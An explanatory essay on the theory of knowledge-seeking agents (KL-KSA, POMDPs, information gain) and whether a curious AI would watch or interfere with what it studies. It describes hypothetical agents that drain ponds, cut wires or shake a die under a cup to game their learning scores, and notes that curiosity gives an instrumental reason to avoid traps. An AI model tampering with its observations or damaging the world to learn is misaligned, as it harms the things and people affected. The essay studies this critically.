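# Would an AI that wants to learn as much as possible watch the world or interfere with it?

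## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An AI that is trying to learn about something can watch it without interfering, or change it and record how it responds. This choice is a topic in the theory of learning agents, which are systems that choose their own actions and observe the results. The choice matters most when people want to preserve the thing being studied. One reason people ask about it is the claim that a very capable and curious AI would spare humanity because people are interesting to study. That claim depends on how such an AI would try to learn about them.

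### A boat on a pond

Suppose an AI wants to learn about a pond and controls a small robot boat with sensors, a camera and a tank of fertiliser. Much of this equipment already exists. *High-Resolution Water Sampling via a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vehicle* (2025) describes a boat that steers itself, draws water into 24 syringes and measures temperature, acidity and dissolved solids on the spot. The AI could anchor the boat and record whatever reaches its sensors. It could also send the boat to the corner it knows least about and point the camera there, or release the fertiliser and see what the algae do.

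Watching, or passive observation, means taking in data without changing the system the data come from, as a boat does when it takes readings at anchor. Ecologists have done this for decades at the Experimental Lakes Area in northwestern Ontario. Garner, Taranu and colleagues (2025), in *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series*, compared fertilised lakes there with two that researchers had sampled regularly but otherwise left mostly alone. One of those two, Lake 224, received metal tracers in 1976. Sampling also changes a system slightly, since a boat that fills a syringe removes about 40 millilitres of water from the pond. In practice, watching means changing the system too little to matter for the question at hand, and someone has to judge how little that is.

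The boat that drives to the unfamiliar corner is exploring. Exploration means choosing actions for what the agent expects them to reveal, whether or not those actions alter the system being studied. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) contrasts robots that follow a fixed route with robots that decide where and when to collect data based on what they currently believe. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points to a large body of work on planning paths that yield the most information, including a drone that looks for weeds in a field. Because these robots move only themselves, they are still watching the field or the water while they explore it.

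An intervention is an action that sets or changes some part of the system being studied. In *Genomic adaptations in information processing underpin trophic strategy*, Okie, Poret-Peterson and colleagues (2020) intervened in a nutrient-poor pond in Cuatro Ciénegas, Mexico, by fertilising it for 32 days. They wanted to know whether scarce nutrients favour microbes with small genomes that need few resources, and they kept some enclosures in the pond unfertilised for comparison. Chlorophyll, a rough measure of algae, ended up 831% higher in the fertilised water, and the average bacterial genome was 25% larger, as they had predicted.

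Interference is an intervention that causes a lasting change in the system. Researchers in Ontario fertilised Lake 226 from 1973 to 1980, and Garner and colleagues report that its chemistry and algae returned to their earlier state within a few years, so this intervention involved little interference. Lake 227 held abundant minnows until 1993, when researchers added northern pike to see how a top predator would affect the algae at the bottom of the food chain. They removed the pike in 1996, but the lake has had no fish since 1997, presumably because the pike ate the minnows.

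Older writers used "interfere" more loosely. In the chapter *Experience* of their *Treatise on Natural Philosophy*, the physicists William Thomson and Peter Guthrie Tait wrote that an astronomer observes by "simply watching" effects, while someone in a laboratory experiments when he starts to "interfere arbitrarily" with causes. In that sense, every experiment interferes. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it matters a great deal to anyone who cares about a pond or lake whether it recovers in a few years or loses its fish.

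### Exploring and interfering at the same time

"Exploration" describes the reason for an action and "interference" describes its effect on the world, so one action can be both. Adding the pike was exploration because researchers did it to learn something, and it was also interference because the lake never returned to its earlier state. Someone who drains a pond to build a car park interferes without exploring.

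The question in the title therefore has two parts. Which informative actions also change the thing observed, and would the agent choose them?

Whether an AI would learn more by watching or by interfering depends on the system and on what it wants to know about it. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* argues that ecologists have to fertilise whole lakes to get reliable answers about long-term effects, because smaller experiments seem to lack some of the processes that govern a real lake. But much can be learned without intervening like this. Garner and colleagues reconstructed about 120 years of algal history from DNA in mud cores taken from lake beds. The cores showed effects of climate warming that decades of monitoring had underestimated, and taking them did the lakes no obvious harm.

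Whether the agent would choose the damaging action depends on what it values. In the Mexican study, Okie and colleagues could not entirely rule out that the enclosures themselves had affected their results. They suggested a repeat with enclosures for both treatments, and raised the possibility of much larger experiments across several ponds, with wider environmental effects. They left it to ecologists and conservationists to discuss whether those experiments would be worth doing. That is sensible if you value ponds for more than what they can teach you. A machine would also need some reason like this to weigh the damage, and being good at learning would not give it one.

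### The loop

Theorists describe this as a loop. The agent, meaning the system that chooses, takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything that responds to the action, returns an observation. The agent then picks its next action based on the history, meaning everything that has happened so far. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on very general learning agents, describes the loop as a game in which the agent and the environment take turns. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given the history and the latest action. The rule that gives the probability of each action, given the history, is called the agent's policy.

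For the boat, "environment" includes the pond, the wind, the motor and the boat's own hull. Only the pond is under study, but the loop has no separate term for the part being studied. Aslanides also notes that the loop places the agent outside its environment, although any real agent is part of the world it acts on.

The standard framework for planning in such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the true state of the world, only clues to it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses two functions to describe how each action changes the world and what the agent observes afterward. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state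 s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then observes o.

Kaelbling and colleagues do not put actions that only gather information in a separate category, because "every action has both types of effect": it changes the world and provides information. Their example is a robot in an office corridor. If it stops to ask the way, it learns something but also loses time and energy. If it drives on, it may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. In an earlier paper, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman also argued that treating all actions alike is simpler.

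In this framework, watching is still an action, but one that does not affect the system. In the best-known toy example in this literature, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent may open either door or listen. Listening lowers the agent's score by one point and gives the correct side 85% of the time. The tiger stays where it is, so T(s, listen, s) = 1. A pond changes by itself, so watching it means taking any action that lets it develop as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

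Some researchers would still prefer a separate category for actions that only gather information. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2010) objects that the original model treats a sensing action as one that also changes the world. This seems to overstate the problem, since the tiger example contains a sensing action that changes nothing. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) gives a better reason. A planner that doesn't separate the two kinds of effect may confuse a plan that makes something true with a plan that finds out whether it is true. For example, a boat instructed to establish that a pond is clear might either clear the pond or check whether it is clear. The paper therefore includes an "inspect" action that yields information and never affects the world. But the designer has to know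 beforehand which actions leave the world unchanged, and a boat's motor stirs up mud even if the designer has classed its action as "inspect".

Watching is therefore just one of the agent's options, and the agent chooses it when it expects better results from watching than from the others. If an agent reliably leaves the pond alone, the reason must be its goal, the drawbacks of interfering, or limits that somebody placed on it.

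*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) separates perception, which changes the agent's beliefs to fit its inputs, from action, which changes the inputs. A system that learns from a fixed dataset has only perception, so the question of whether to watch or interfere doesn't arise until the system can affect what it will see next.

### Belief, uncertainty and looking ahead

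Suppose the boat has two hypotheses about what holds back the pond's algae, a shortage of phosphorus or a shortage of nitrogen. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives these hypotheses before an observation, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the observation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next observation. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the boat sees, which is why Aslanides warns against ruling anything out in advance.

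In a POMDP the agent applies the same rule to the state of the world. As *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains, the whole history of actions and observations then boils down to a single belief b, a probability for each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all the states the world might have been in before. The agent first works out where its action has probably taken the world, and then corrects that guess by what it observed. An agent that acts on what it studies has to do both, or it will mistake its own effects for facts about the pond.

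The planner in this formula knows T and O, the rules of its world, and is unsure only of the present state. The boat and the agents that Aslanides describes have a harder problem because they must also learn the rules.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains, in bits. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-two logarithm, with the sign reversed. A toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a toss of a coin with heads on both sides has none. It matters what the uncertainty is about, because an agent that is certain a coin is fair has nothing left to learn about the coin but still has one bit of uncertainty about every toss.

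The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts results when it chooses. Some agents count a fixed number of steps. Others count all future results but give later ones less and less weight, so the distant future hardly affects the choice. According to *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, the early years of adding phosphorus to Lake 261 gave misleading results because the lake's nitrogen supply builds up very slowly. An agent that looks ahead only to the end of the summer would see no point in starting such a slow experiment, and would have no reason to care if a quick one damaged the lake the following year. A longer horizon makes slow experiments more attractive but also makes lasting damage count, so it is hard to say in general whether it favours watching or interfering.

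### Knowledge as an end and as a means

In this literature, an agent "wants" something if its rule for comparing actions gives higher scores to actions that get it. Knowledge can affect the score in two ways.

For most agents, knowledge is a means to some other goal. The agent in front of the doors wants to get the reward and avoid the tiger, and it listens only because this helps. Kaelbling and colleagues found that its best long-run policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. The agent is then about 97% sure, and becoming surer is not worth losing another point. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the increase in future reward that the agent expects from gathering it instead of doing something else.

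Other agents seek knowledge for its own sake. Hafner and colleagues list gaining information as an objective a designer can give an agent, and suggest that with a rich enough model of the world, rewards for particular tasks become optional. The purest case is the knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to learn about its environment. If such an agent wanted to know where the tiger was, being 97% sure would not give it a reason to stop listening.

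Neither type of AI is obviously safer. An AI that learns in order to achieve another goal will stop experimenting once it knows enough to achieve it, but after that it will care only about the parts of the world that matter to that goal. An AI that wants to understand the world for its own sake will stay interested in it for longer, but will also keep its reasons to interfere.

### Two meanings of "converge"

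The word "converge" causes confusion in this area because people use it for two different things.

Sometimes it refers to what one agent does in the long run. The formal version is asymptotic optimality, which means that the expected value of the agent's behavior approaches, over time, the best value achievable from the agent's current situation. Aslanides points out that an agent that has fallen into a trap, a situation with no way out, therefore counts as optimal from then on, because nothing else could do better from inside the trap.

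At other times "converge" means that many different agents would do the same thing, whatever their goals. For example, one might argue that almost any agent would gather information, since information makes almost any goal easier to reach. This is a claim about possible agents in general, and it can be true even if no single agent's behavior ever stops changing.

The prediction that curious AIs would converge on leaving people alone could mean that one such system would eventually stop interfering with people, or that all such systems would leave people alone however they were built. These two claims need different arguments. A system that eventually stops interfering may also do a lot of damage first.

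## Agents built to want only knowledge

The most complete description of an AI that wants only knowledge comes from a small field of theory that studies ideal learning agents and mostly ignores how much computing they would need. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher or rewards and whose goal is to explore its whole world in the best possible way. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a version for worlds that involve chance, which they named KL-KSA. KSA stands for "knowledge-seeking agent", and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

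KL-KSA takes whichever action it expects to teach it most. In many situations that means interfering, though it has no built-in preference for interfering over watching.

### Hypotheses, prior and policy

The agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each a complete account of how the environment might respond to anything the agent does. The class can be infinite but must be countable, meaning one could number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The agent gives every hypothesis a prior probability above zero.

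KL-KSA works with any countable class and any prior. Orseau and colleagues focus on the most ambitious case, in which the class contains every environment that a computer program could generate, including environments with randomness. Their prior builds on Ray Solomonoff's proposal to treat simpler explanations as more probable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write a prior of this kind as 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable.

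The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected information gain up to its horizon. It takes the first action, observes the result, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans again.

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) points out that information gain depends on the learner's own class of models, so it is not an objective measure of how much there is to know. If all of an agent's hypotheses make the same predictions about the fish in a pond, the agent expects to learn nothing from the fish, however little it knows about them.

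### How the agent scores an action

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define the agent's score for a single step as the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. The agent can't know beforehand what it will observe, so it averages over the possibilities. The expected information gain of an action a is

IG(a) = Σ ξ(e) × [Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)],

where the sum runs over every observation e that might follow the action. Ent is entropy in bits, w is the set of probabilities that the agent gives its hypotheses now, and w | e is the set it would hold after observing e. The symbol ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the agent's mixture, which is its overall prediction. The agent calculates the mixture by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

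ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e).

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is one hypothesis, w(ν) is its current probability, and ν(e) is the probability of e after action a if ν is true. The sum is over all hypotheses.

A different formula always gives the same expected gain:

IG(a) = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ), where KL(ν ‖ ξ) = Σ ν(e) × log₂(ν(e) / ξ(e)).

KL(ν ‖ ξ) is the divergence between what one hypothesis predicts and what the agent predicts overall. It is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weights w(ν) are the agent's posterior given everything before the new observation.

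The entropy version describes the agent's goal of reducing uncertainty, but the divergence version is more useful for predicting its behavior. The agent will go wherever its plausible hypotheses disagree most about what will happen. An observation that is equally random under every hypothesis scores zero, so KL-KSA ignores noise, unlike some related agents that seek out improbable observations. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses the same quantity as the mutual information between the agent's future sensor readings and the unknown features of its environment, meaning how much the readings would reveal about those features.

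### A lamp and a switch

Suppose an agent is in a room with a lamp and a switch, and it has two hypotheses. Pressing the switch lights the lamp with probability 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.1 under hypothesis B. The lamp stays dark if nobody presses the switch. The agent considers A and B equally likely, so it has one bit of uncertainty.

If the agent watches, it will see a dark lamp whichever hypothesis is true, so its probabilities stay at one half each and its expected information gain is 0 bits.

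If it presses the switch, its mixture gives the lamp a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. If the lamp lights, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.9. If the lamp stays dark, B rises to 0.9 instead. Either way the agent ends up with a 90/10 split, which has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The divergence formula gives the same answer. For hypothesis A,

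KL = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53,

and the figure for B is the same by symmetry, so the weighted average is 0.53 as well.

The agent presses the switch because pressing is worth 0.53 bits and watching is worth 0. It would press even for a thousandth of a bit, since pressing carries no penalty.

If the lamp lights, the agent gives A a probability of 0.9, and a second press has an expected gain of about 0.21 bits. If the lamp lights again, the probability of A rises to nearly 0.99. If it stays dark, the two results cancel out and A returns to its original probability, leaving the agent more uncertain than it was before the second press. An observation can therefore lower the agent's score, even though no action has a negative expected gain. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* describes a different score, which measures how far each observation moves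 the learner's beliefs in any direction. The dark lamp counts as a gain on that score, but the two scores have the same average for a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

The agent never becomes completely certain, so it always expects to gain some information from another press. Unlike the agent that was listening for the tiger, KL-KSA would stop pressing this switch only if it had something more informative to do. But its expected gains get smaller, because their total can't exceed the one bit of uncertainty it started with.

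The result would be different if someone else in the room pressed the switch once a minute, because watching that person's next press would be worth as much to the agent as pressing the switch. KL-KSA assigns no extra value to intervening, so whether it intervenes depends on what it could learn without doing so.

### Planning several steps ahead

If the switch is in the next room, walking there teaches the agent nothing by itself. An agent that plans only one step ahead therefore gives walking and staying put the same score of zero, while one that plans two steps ahead walks there so that it can press the switch.

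Leike and Hutter handle this by giving the agent a lifetime that ends at step m and counting all the information it receives up to then. Leaving aside a technical correction, the value of a policy at step t is

V = Σ w(ν) × Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ) × log₂[ν(eₜ…eₘ) / ξ(eₜ…eₘ)].

This is the same divergence formula, applied to predictions about entire sequences of observations, from step t to step m, under the actions the policy would choose. The agent can therefore spend a long time on preparations that teach it nothing, such as building a laboratory, if it expects to learn enough from the experiments afterwards.

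### Nothing to lose by exploring

Most learning agents face a conflict between exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means using what the agent already knows to collect rewards. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on very general learning agents, Leike (2016) writes that exploration makes the agent give up immediate rewards and is dangerous because the agent may fall into a trap. Exploring can still lead to more reward in the long run, and there is no generally accepted way to decide how much to explore.

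The best-known ideal agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter designed to maximise rewards in any computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) argues that AIXI does not explore enough and can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. For example, an agent might receive a small, steady reward for sitting still and wrongly believe that pressing a switch would give it a terrible shock. It would never press the switch, so it would never discover its mistake.

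KL-KSA does not have this problem. Aslanides notes that knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in their utility function, the rule that scores what happens to them. In KL-KSA, information takes the place of reward, so the most informative action is also the most rewarding. Aslanides and colleagues write that this "collapses the exploration-exploitation trade-off to simply exploration". The agent in the room would press the switch even if it expected a shock, because shocks don't lower its utility.

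The agent still has to choose between experiments because it doesn't have time for all of them. But information is the only thing it can lose by experimenting, so it lacks the ordinary reason to stop, which is having something better to do than learn.

### What the agent learns about actions it never takes

The main theoretical result about KL-KSA is that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Normally, an agent that has taken only one of two roads at a fork would know little about the other.

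Roughly, if the agent's starting uncertainty is finite, it can't expect to keep gaining large amounts of information forever, so the expected gain from even its best plan must shrink towards zero. The expected gain from every other plan is no larger, so it must shrink too. A plan's expected gain is close to zero only if the hypotheses the agent still takes seriously predict nearly the same results for that plan. The true hypothesis is among them, because with probability one the evidence does not drive its probability to zero. The agent's predictions therefore become nearly right, even for plans it will never carry out.

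This result requires the true environment to be in the agent's class of environments from the beginning, with a prior above zero. If the class contains all computable environments, this means assuming that the world is computable. The result also describes only the long run and does not establish how long the agent will take to learn any particular thing. Leike and Hutter say the agent also has strong asymptotic optimality in the narrower class of deterministic computable environments.

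The predictions also start from the agent's situation at the time. An agent that drained a pond in its first week may eventually learn to predict what any action would do to the dry bed without ever finding out how the pond would have developed if left alone.

Leike and Hutter contrast KL-KSA with an ordinary Bayesian agent that uses Solomonoff's prior. The Bayesian agent eventually learns how well its own policy does, but it does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent whose policy is only to watch can therefore become excellent at predicting what it will see next and still have no idea what would happen if it touched anything. In the room with the lamp, it would still have one bit of uncertainty no matter how long it watched.

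KL-KSA can't just watch forever while there is still a lot it could learn by acting. It may watch for a long time if watching teaches it more, and watching may even teach it what it would otherwise have to act to learn. Anyone who hopes that a knowledge-seeking AI would be a patient observer is therefore assuming that observation can teach it enough.

Removing every action except watching turns KL-KSA into a watcher. The result about untried actions then holds trivially, because there are none. But this restraint comes from whoever limited the agent's options, not from the agent's goal.

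### Traps

Orseau and colleagues also report that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Much of the theory of learning agents doesn't deal with traps because it assumes that the environment is ergodic, an assumption KL-KSA doesn't need. Aslanides informally describes an ergodic environment as one in which the agent can always move around freely and never makes a mistake it can't recover from.

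The formula shows why the agent would stay away from a trap. If the agent knows that nothing new can happen to it inside, every step it spends there is worth 0 bits, and by going in it would give up everything it could have learned elsewhere. A curious agent therefore has a reason to stay able to act and observe, even though nobody gave it self-preservation as a goal.

KL-KSA is not cautious in general. An agent can avoid a trap only if it has some idea where the trap is. Suppose a door leads, with probability one half, to a trap, and otherwise to a room the agent can leave again. The agent would learn one bit by going through. If it could learn another 5 bits elsewhere, going through the door first has an expected value of 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 bits. If its horizon is long enough, the agent will instead learn the 5 bits first and then go through the door, for a total of 6 bits.

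An agent like KL-KSA avoids traps that would limit its own learning. Lake 227 lost its fish, but researchers could keep studying the lake and its algae. Losing the fish would matter to such an agent only to the extent that it still had something to learn from them. The agent would not avoid a situation it could never leave, as long as it expected to keep learning there.

### Why nobody can build the ideal agent

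In its most general form, KL-KSA has to consider every computable environment, which no computer can do. Leike and Hutter asked how uncomputable the agent is. They argue that an ideal model is useless unless an ordinary computer can at least approximate it, a requirement they express as limit computability.

A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce better and better guesses at it. You can stop the program at any time and take its latest guess, but you generally can't tell whether it has run long enough for that guess to be close to the right answer.

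Leike and Hutter proved that, for KL-KSA with a finite lifetime, some policies that come within any chosen margin of the best possible information gain meet this standard. For an exactly optimal policy, they proved only that a machine could compute it with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. They expected that nobody could improve on this result, but left the question open.

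The difference comes from ties and near-ties. Suppose watching and pressing look equally informative after a billion steps of calculation. They might be exactly equal, or another billion steps might show that one is slightly better. An exactly optimal agent has to pick the better one if there is one, while an approximately optimal agent can pick either and lose very little information. But the choice may matter a lot to anyone who cares about what the agent is studying.

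A real machine would consider a much smaller class of hypotheses, which might not include the truth, and would plan only a short way ahead, so the theorems about the ideal agent would not automatically apply to it. They are more useful as a guide to what the goal would lead an agent to do if its abilities weren't limited.

Leike and Hutter also used a knowledge-seeker as a component of another agent, BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed. BayesExp mostly pursues rewards but switches to KL-KSA's policy for a while whenever the expected information gain rises above a threshold, which falls over time. Lattimore showed that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with chance, meaning that the average gap between its performance and the best available shrinks to zero. The result requires that the agent's horizon not grow too fast as it gets older. Leike and Hutter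 constructed a version of BayesExp that is limit computable.

BayesExp spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, because it seeks reward and explores only to get better at obtaining it. An agent designed this way would eventually have little reason to experiment. KL-KSA seeks only knowledge, so it has no other aim to return to after a period of exploration.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

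Orseau and colleagues tested KL-KSA in a few toy experiments in 2013. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared several agents from this family more systematically in a simulated maze.

The maze was a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, and the agent started in the top left corner. It could move in four directions or stand still. It could observe only its rewards and whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 each time the agent was on it. The agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, although only the reward-seeking agents chose their actions to gain points. Each agent planned 6 steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

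The agents could not consider every possible maze. Even a 6 by 6 grid with only two types of tile has about 70 billion layouts. The researchers used two simpler models instead. In the first, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. In the second, it was uncertain about every tile, and about how many dispensers there were and how often they gave rewards.

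With the first model, KL-KSA had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. Every action then scored zero, so it wandered at random. It explored only slightly more of the maze than two related agents that look for improbable observations. Those agents stayed at the dispenser because its output was unpredictable.

With the second model, there was much more to learn, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two. In one illustrated run, it came across the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had visited before. A reward-seeking agent modelled on AIXI effectively stopped exploring at around step 150 with either model.

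These experiments confirm that the goal has roughly the effect the theory predicts, even with a short horizon and crude approximations. The effect also depends heavily on the agent's hypotheses, since with the same goal the agent wandered aimlessly using one model and explored thoroughly using the other. But we can learn little from them about interference. Nothing in the maze could break, and the agent changed only its own position, so it never had to choose between learning about something and preserving it.

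### What the score leaves out

KL-KSA's score depends only on the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses. Nothing else in the world affects it directly, including whether anyone gets hurt.

Suppose that pressing the switch also drains a pond, and that hypotheses A and B both predict this with certainty. The agent learns nothing from the draining, and the expected gain from pressing is still 0.53 bits. This agent values two experiments equally if it expects to learn the same amount from each, even if one is harmless and the other kills everything in the pond.

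The agent might delay pressing the switch if it expected to learn something from the pond. If it could learn 2 bits by studying the water for a month, and its horizon was long enough, it would study the water before pressing the switch. This gives the agent a reason to leave the pond alone, but only while it expects to learn more from studying the pond than from draining it.

KL-KSA also has no preference for leaving things as they are. In the maze, standing still was one of five actions, and the agent scored it the same way as the other four. Once an agent has learned everything, every action is worth 0 bits, so its goal gives it no reason to favour harmless actions. When this happened, the version in the maze chose at random.

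A designer could fix part of this by subtracting points from the agent's score for damage. The framework that Aslanides and colleagues use allows this, because the score can be any function of the agent's history of actions and observations. But the agent would again have to weigh learning against another goal. The designer would also have to define damage in terms of what the agent can observe, and decide how many bits of knowledge would offset a given amount of damage.

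## Learning goals that reward tampering with the evidence

KL-KSA, the agent that pressed the lamp switch, follows one definition of learning. Other definitions sound just as reasonable. A designer might reward an AI for predicting correctly, finding surprises, becoming less uncertain, or finding shorter descriptions of its data. These goals can lead an agent to treat the world very differently, and some give it a reason to tamper with what it observes.

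Suppose there is also a fair four-sided die in the room with the lamp. The agent knows that the die is fair, so hypotheses A and B both give each face a probability of one quarter. The agent can watch the dark lamp, press the switch or roll the die. This is what it can expect from its next step:

| Action | Chance that its best guess is right | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
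| Watch the dark lamp | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Press the switch | 50% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Roll the die | 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that wants to predict correctly will watch the lamp, one that wants surprises will roll the die, and one that wants information gain will press the switch, even if all three start with the same beliefs.

### Predicting correctly

People judge theories by their predictions, so it seems natural to judge a learning machine the same way. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a prediction-seeking agent that earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.

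But the agent also influences what it will have to predict. In the room, it would keep watching the dark lamp even after learning all about the switch, because it could never predict the result of a press correctly more than 90% of the time. It watches the lamp only because a dark lamp is easy to predict, though it might look like a patient observer. If someone else kept pressing the switch, the agent would have a reason to look away or cut the wire. It might predict wrongly while cutting the wire, but after that it would always be right. It would have a similar reason to drain a pond, because a drained pond is easier to predict than a living one.

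In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau warned about the related mistake of defining "seeking knowledge" as learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal could jump into a trap where it observes the same thing whatever it does, because its predictions would then be perfect.

One way to fix this is to reward predictions only when there is something to predict. In *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Still and Precup reward an agent for how much its current state and action reveal about the next state. The reward is zero if nothing ever changes or if everything is noise. They test it in a world with two states. In the reliable state, the agent can choose to stay or leave. In the unreliable state, it has an even chance of ending up in either state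 whatever it does. When it is in the reliable state, their agent stays with probability ¾, so it keeps going back to the unreliable one.

Still and Precup report that if the formula leaves out the action and uses only the current state, the agent instead stays in the reliable state forever. This result seems to depend on their method, which improves the policy one step at a time. Under this formula, an agent that never leaves would score zero, because its state never changes, while one that always left the reliable state would average about 0.25 bits per step.

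### The dark room

Active inference, the theory that brains work to keep surprise low, has prompted a similar dispute. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) describes the critics' puzzle of why animals, if they want to avoid surprises, don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) discusses two replies. One is that an animal's body leads it to expect food and warmth, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. The other is that an animal that wants to avoid surprises in the long run needs to understand its world, so it will accept some surprises now. Mathematically, the agent minimises "expected free energy", which includes a term that rewards expected information gain and so leads the agent to leave the room.

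Seth and colleagues say the information term follows from the theory rather than being added just to answer the objection. But *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* shows that one can replace expected free energy with other goals, including knowledge-seeking, and keep much of the original approach. The information term therefore looks more like a choice of goal than a necessary consequence of starting from surprise. Hafner and colleagues, who include Karl Friston, the theory's main proponent, also write that minimising surprise can have trivial solutions and that information-gain terms prevent this.

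The first reply implies that an agent might interfere with the world to make it match what the agent expects. An animal that expects to be warm will act to stay warm. A robot boat built to "expect" clear water could reduce its surprise by making the pond clearer.

### Seeking surprise

The opposite approach is to reward the agent for observations it did not expect. If the agent assigned probability p to an observation, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An entropy-seeking agent chooses the actions with the highest expected surprise, which is the entropy of its predictions about what it will observe.

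This works well in a world without chance. If every hypothesis predicts exactly one result for each action, the agent can be unsure of the result only because it is unsure which hypothesis is true. As Leike notes, seeking entropy and seeking information are then the same thing. In general, though, expected surprise has two parts:

expected surprise = expected information gain + average noise,

where the noise is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, averaged over its hypotheses. For the switch, the calculation is 1 = 0.53 + 0.47. For the die, it is 2 = 0 + 2.

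The entropy-seeker therefore rolls the die forever. Every roll has an expected surprise of 2 bits, while the switch's expected surprise is lower and falls towards 0.47 bits as the agent learns how it works. A die with 1,024 faces would give 10 bits per roll, so the agent would also have a reason to find or build better sources of noise.

Orseau described this problem in his own 2011 agent in an interview with MIRI. The agent may treat noise as information and watch a detuned television forever, which he said one could well consider a kind of self-delusion. He thought that KL-KSA, which ignores noise, would also be less obsessive in worlds without chance, sometimes leaving one source of information to explore elsewhere before coming back.

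Entropy-seeking can fail even without dice or televisions if the world might end. Leike gives an example with two actions and two equally likely hypotheses. The first action has a 10% chance of producing an observation that reveals which hypothesis is true, and otherwise the world ends. The second has a 50% chance of producing an observation that both hypotheses predict, and otherwise the world ends. The second action's observation is surprising only because the world might have ended instead, but the agent scores that action at 0.5 bits and the first at about 0.43 bits. It therefore chooses the second action, which can't teach it which hypothesis is true.

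### Information gain about what?

Information gain solves the noisy die problem, but a designer still has to decide what the agent should learn about. Hafner and colleagues distinguish agents built to learn the hidden state of their environment, which might open a door to see what is behind it, from agents built to learn the environment's rules.

Suppose the die is under a cup, and the agent's score for each look is how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the state of the room. Shaking the cup leaves the agent with 2 bits of uncertainty about the die, and looking removes them. The agent can repeat this as often as it likes, earning 2 bits each time. A boat with this kind of goal could scatter the fish in a pond every morning and then spend the day finding them.

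A designer could prevent this by subtracting the uncertainty that the agent creates. Shaking the cup would then lower the agent's score by 2 bits, and looking would raise it by the same amount. KL-KSA would not shake the cup just to look at the result if it knew the die was fair, because neither of its hypotheses about this room predicts how the next roll will land.

Designers also have to decide which facts count toward the learning goal. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) lists six measures for assessing or guiding exploration. Little and Sommer judge their agents by "missing information", which adds up the divergence between the truth and the agent's model for every action in every state. The agent can't calculate this because it doesn't know the truth, so their proposed explorer chooses actions by how much it expects each to improve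 its model.

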